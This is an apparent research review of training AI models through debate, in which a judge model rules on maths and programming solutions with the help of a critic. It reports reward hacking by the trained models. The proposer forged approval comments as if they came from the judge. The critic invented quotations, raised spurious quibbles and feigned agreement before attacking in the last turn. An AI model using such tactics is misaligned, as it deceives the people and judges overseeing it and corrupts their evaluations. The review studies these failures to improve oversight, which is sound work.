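Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments approving her own solution as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of solutions. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

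In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. Alice noted that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that the secretary would always type letter 9 next. But the secretary may have already typed letter 9, or may type other letters before it arrives. Counting those cases gives 704.

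Alice's solution included remarks that Bob could find no flaws, although there was no Bob in that debate. The judge repeated her argument and accepted her answer of 128. At one point it described letter 9 as coming last, though Alice had put it first, and missed the difference. An objection to the assumption about letter 9 would have given the judge a specific claim to check.

### What the word limit does and doesn't enforce

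In the runs with a critic, Bob was instructed to find the single error that changed the outcome and explain it clearly, but nothing enforced this. His reward depended on the judge's verdicts, with deductions only for faulty formatting or too many words, so he could get the same reward without naming a step if the judge accepted his argument.

The researchers tried two versions of Bob's instructions. One told him to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm that a correct solution was correct. The other told him that if he found no mistake, he should tell the judge which part of the solution to examine most closely instead of conceding. Bob often conceded early in training, but by late in training he rarely did under either version. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers were real or complex. He won some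 of the eight verdicts with these quibbles, but seldom a majority.

Bob's critiques had an enforced limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and he lost reward in proportion to any excess. In early trials without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those trials.

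The OpenAI team had limited length mainly to keep the judge's reading short. Here the limit stops the critic from winning by writing more. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy, although at the 150-word limit Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate.

A word limit doesn't make a critique specific. Bob could spend 50 words on one faulty line or on insisting that the whole solution was hopeless. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, he tried to point out real mistakes when there were any, but he also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge rule against Alice. The limit can also keep him from properly explaining a subtle error, so the judge might side with Alice.

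Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts are. They can tolerate his dishonesty because they discard his critiques after training and keep only Alice's first answer, so his false objections matter only if they make Alice's solutions worse. Someone using the debate itself to check an answer would need his objections to be more reliable.

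### Three objections to a solution

Transcripts from these runs show what information Bob's critiques gave the judge. The researchers chose these transcripts as illustrations, so the selection doesn't show how common each kind of critique is.

In one problem, x, y and z are positive numbers, and the sums x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z add up to 8. The task is to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. If the first sum is E, the second is 8 − E, so the product is E(8 − E). Alice showed that E must be at least about 3.62 and calculated the product at that value as about 15.86.

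Under a limit of 100 words, Bob objected that E can't equal 3.62. The judge could check this. At that value, the three fractions in the first sum would all have to be equal. Their product is always 1, so each would be 1 and E would be 3. The judge also tried several ways of finding the true minimum, about 15.97, without success. It still ruled for Bob, because Alice's answer had to be wrong if no x, y and z could produce her minimum.

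In another debate, Alice had to find every x for which log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence, in which each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number. She used the rule that the middle term squared equals the product of the outer two, and separately checked the case where the first term is zero. Her answers, 64 and 1/4, were correct. Bob said she had made a "single, outcome-changing error" by using the rule in a contradictory way.

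That objection identifies a step as precisely as the one about E, but it is false. The judge worked through the case Bob disputed, where x is 1 and the terms are 0, 1 and 2/3. No number multiplied by 0 gives 1, so Alice was right to exclude that case. The judge could reject Bob's objection because it was specific enough to test.

In the third critique, Bob alleged no error. Alice had correctly solved xʸ = yˣ with y equal to three quarters of x, and Bob only asked the judge to look carefully at her calculation of where a certain function rises and falls. Alice replied that the calculation was standard, and the judge ruled for her. A mistake there wouldn't have changed her answer, because she could get x without it by taking logarithms and substituting for y.

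### Ruling on a step and ruling on an answer

Under the OpenAI rules, the judge decides the debate by ruling on the last disputed claim. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, only Alice's final answer counts, so the judge may fully accept an objection and still have to rule for her.

This makes the judge's job harder. If it finds a flaw in Alice's reasoning, it may have to solve the problem itself to find out whether her answer is right. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. A weaker judge is less likely to manage the extra work.

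One of their transcripts, which includes no critique, shows the difficulty. In some runs, the researchers instructed Alice to hide a mistake and give a wrong answer, to see whether training would override the instruction. It largely did, and she went back to solving problems properly. Early in one such run, she had to find the smallest whole number n for which n and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root all round down to different numbers. Her method produced no solution, but she answered 1,024 without explanation.

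A judge ruling on the derivation could have stopped at that unexplained jump, but this one had to find out whether 1,024 was the right answer. The correct answer is 4,096. The judge first calculated the rounded eighth root as 1, then wrote that 1,024 was the known answer to the problem, and only later found that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. It ruled against Alice after a long and partly mistaken calculation.

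Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, ran some trial debates on mathematics but excluded them from their results because the answer could be right when the reasoning was not, or the reverse. In one, the proposer answered 300 to a problem about giving candy to 25 students. The critic checked the arithmetic and agreed without questioning how the proposer had interpreted the problem, but the official answer was different. In another, the proposer assumed without proof that a certain sequence gave the largest possible ratio. The critic did not challenge this, and the final answer was still correct.

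If researchers score the second debate by its final answer, it counts as a success even though the critic missed the most important gap. If the critic had disputed the step containing that gap, a ruling on the step would have exposed it. Ruling on the disputed step therefore rewards critics for finding such gaps, but when only the answer counts, a critic has little reason to report a gap that doesn't affect it.

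### A check the judge can carry out

Elasky and colleagues ran their measurements on 976 programming problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program works, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the answer is a grid of coloured cells that must be exactly right. They didn't train any models. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons, but didn't have to quote a faulty line. The judge saw the problem, the solution and what both debaters wrote, then ruled on whether the whole solution was correct.

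They compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. Their measure, macro-F1, weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The table also shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
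|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped the first three judges, but the last two changes are too small to distinguish from zero. In the first three pairings, the share of all problems on which the judge approved a wrong solution fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

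Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. Neither condition held in the two pairings where debate didn't help. The critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own once it had a critique to read.

The first condition also limits how much a better judge can gain from debate. Replacing the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B reduced the benefit of debate from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge needed less help. Giving the original judge simpler instructions reduced the benefit to 7.3 points.

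A debate about trees shows what a useful objection looks like. A program had to build a tree from a given number of points, called nodes, so that the sizes of all its branches added up to a given total. A branch is a node and everything below it. The program accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, found nothing wrong, and approved the program.

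The critic objected that the total for n nodes can't be less than 2n − 1. The lowest total comes from a tree with one node at the top and all the others directly beneath it, where the top branch contains n nodes and the other n − 1 branches contain one each. The judge rederived this bound and then tried a case neither debater had used. With three nodes, the sizes came to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the requested total was 3. The judge rejected the program, which passed only four of its ten hidden tests.

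A specific objection helps only if the judge checks it. In a debate between the gpt-oss models, a program printed 4 for an input of 0, when the correct output was 1. The critic named that input and the correct output, but was wrong about what the program would print. The judge could have settled the dispute by tracing three lines of code. Instead, it wrote a table that included a special rule for 0, which the program didn't have, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

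Critics also made false objections that were just as specific. One critic traced a correct program step by step but skipped a line that updated a counter, so it concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing line, the critic repeated the same trace. False objections occurred in 1% to 2% of the logic debates and 3% to 11% of the programming debates, and critics more often erred by approving wrong solutions.

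The explanation rests on only five pairings. The figures for how often judges checked come from a Claude Opus model that reviewed the transcripts, and nobody compared its labels with those of human reviewers. In programming debates, it reviewed a sample of about 20 transcripts for each type of right or wrong verdict.

### Spurious critiques and the effect of another round

Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution first and can tailor its attack to it. Kenton and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of letting Alice reply, but found no benefit in early trials with their usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself.

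Against this judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He made up quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. His valid objections were mostly about errors she made when copying from one line to the next. The judge was easily swayed, but a rebuttal from Alice helped. Her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the stronger judge and no rebuttal, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The rebuttals were not especially good arguments. Alice also began writing in capital letters and making accusations against Bob.

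The invented quotations matter for any rule that requires a critic to quote the disputed step. A simple text search could check whether the quoted words appear in the solution, but not whether the critic is right about them.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which Alice's counterpart also became more accurate but the judge got worse. An open Qwen model played both debaters on easier competition problems, and a small Llama model judged whether the solution was valid. The critic could win without identifying a faulty step, and it learned to do so. It used harsh, emotional language to claim that correct solutions were incomplete or fell short of a proper proof. These are spurious critiques, which the critic makes because they persuade the judge, whether or not anything is wrong.

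In one version of that experiment, the proposer could reply to the critic, but the critic had the final turn. The critic learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A stronger judge resisted for longer but showed the same trend. An extra round can therefore make the judge's decisions worse if the critic gets the last word, whereas in the DeepMind experiment Alice had the last word in her rebuttal.

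Accuracy can still rise when the judge is likely to reject both good and bad solutions, because a good one may win more often than a bad one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model already solved most of its problems at the start, and that this led the other team to restrict how much the model could reason. The published curves also come from a single random seed, so the size of the accuracy gain is uncertain.

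Gould and colleagues (2026) used less compute by approximating training with best-of-N sampling, generating several responses and keeping the one that scored best. Kenton and colleagues report that adding rounds with a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic against its opponent added little. That fits the DeepMind result that a critic can help even a judge it partly misleads, though it doesn't show that further rounds would stop spurious critiques.

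Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge reached the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. The critics in the study weren't trained against the judge, though, so they had no chance to learn tactics that a rebuttal might counter.

### Isolating the effect of naming a step

None of these experiments compares the same debates with and without a requirement that the critic quote the disputed step, so they show that a judge can use a specific objection, but not how much of the benefit comes from its specificity. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, the critic opened by telling the judge both that it disagreed and why. Even without the reasons, a judge might improve by checking more carefully whenever a better-informed model disagrees.

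Kenton and colleagues tested a different way of making solutions easier to check. They had Alice write her solution as numbered steps, each with a length limit, for a judge that saw no critique. Alice's accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. The judge still had to examine every step, since nobody told it which one was in dispute.

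Another of their tests separates finding a mistake from explaining it. They trained Bob on solutions from a fixed model, using the true answers. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or its verdicts too hard to change. Either problem would also limit what Bob could achieve by naming the right step.

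A direct test could use solutions in which people have already marked the first faulty step, such as those in *Hard2Verify*. The same critic would write two critiques of each solution, one that had to quote a step and one that didn't have to, and the same judge would rule on both. The test would also need correct solutions, because a critic required to quote a step would have to object to a sound one, and the judge may believe the objection. Separate rulings on the quoted step and the final answer would show where the judge goes wrong.

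Such a test, like all the debates in these experiments, would still involve solutions that a critic can read from beginning to end. Elasky and colleagues say that the concern about obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their debates. A critic that has read every line of a one-page solution may still overlook a mistake, but it has a much better chance of finding one than Barnes had with the water pipes.
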